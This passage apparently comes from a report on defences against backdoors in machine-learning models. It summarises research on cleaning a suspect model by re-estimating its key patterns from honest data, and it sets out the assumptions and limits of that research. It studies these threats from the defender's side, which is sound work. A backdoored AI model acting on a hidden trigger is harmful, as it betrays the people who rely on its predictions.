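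Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show how to clean the whole model at once when the inputs are yes-or-no values and the correct answer depends mainly on a few strong patterns in them, as it does in a shallow decision tree. The defender queries the model to find which patterns matter, then measures the strength of each one from fresh, honest data instead of from the attacker's model. The attacker can't hide a strong true pattern without making the model noticeably inaccurate.

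All these methods require the suspect model to be accurate on average, which the defender can check with a modest number of honest examples. They also require the true answers to have a simple known form, and the proofs assume that the defender knows how the inputs are distributed. The attacker may choose which input to target but not the task. Christiano and colleagues instead assume that the attacker chooses the task and the trigger is drawn at random.

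The requirement for a simple known form rules out most of the models in this report. Nobody has shown that the correct labels of photographs, or good answers to written questions, are close to a linear function or a low-degree polynomial of the inputs. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that such methods could one day work on real models. Even if they did, the methods would protect a company that wants safe predictions, but an investigator couldn't use them to determine whether the supplier had planted a backdoor.
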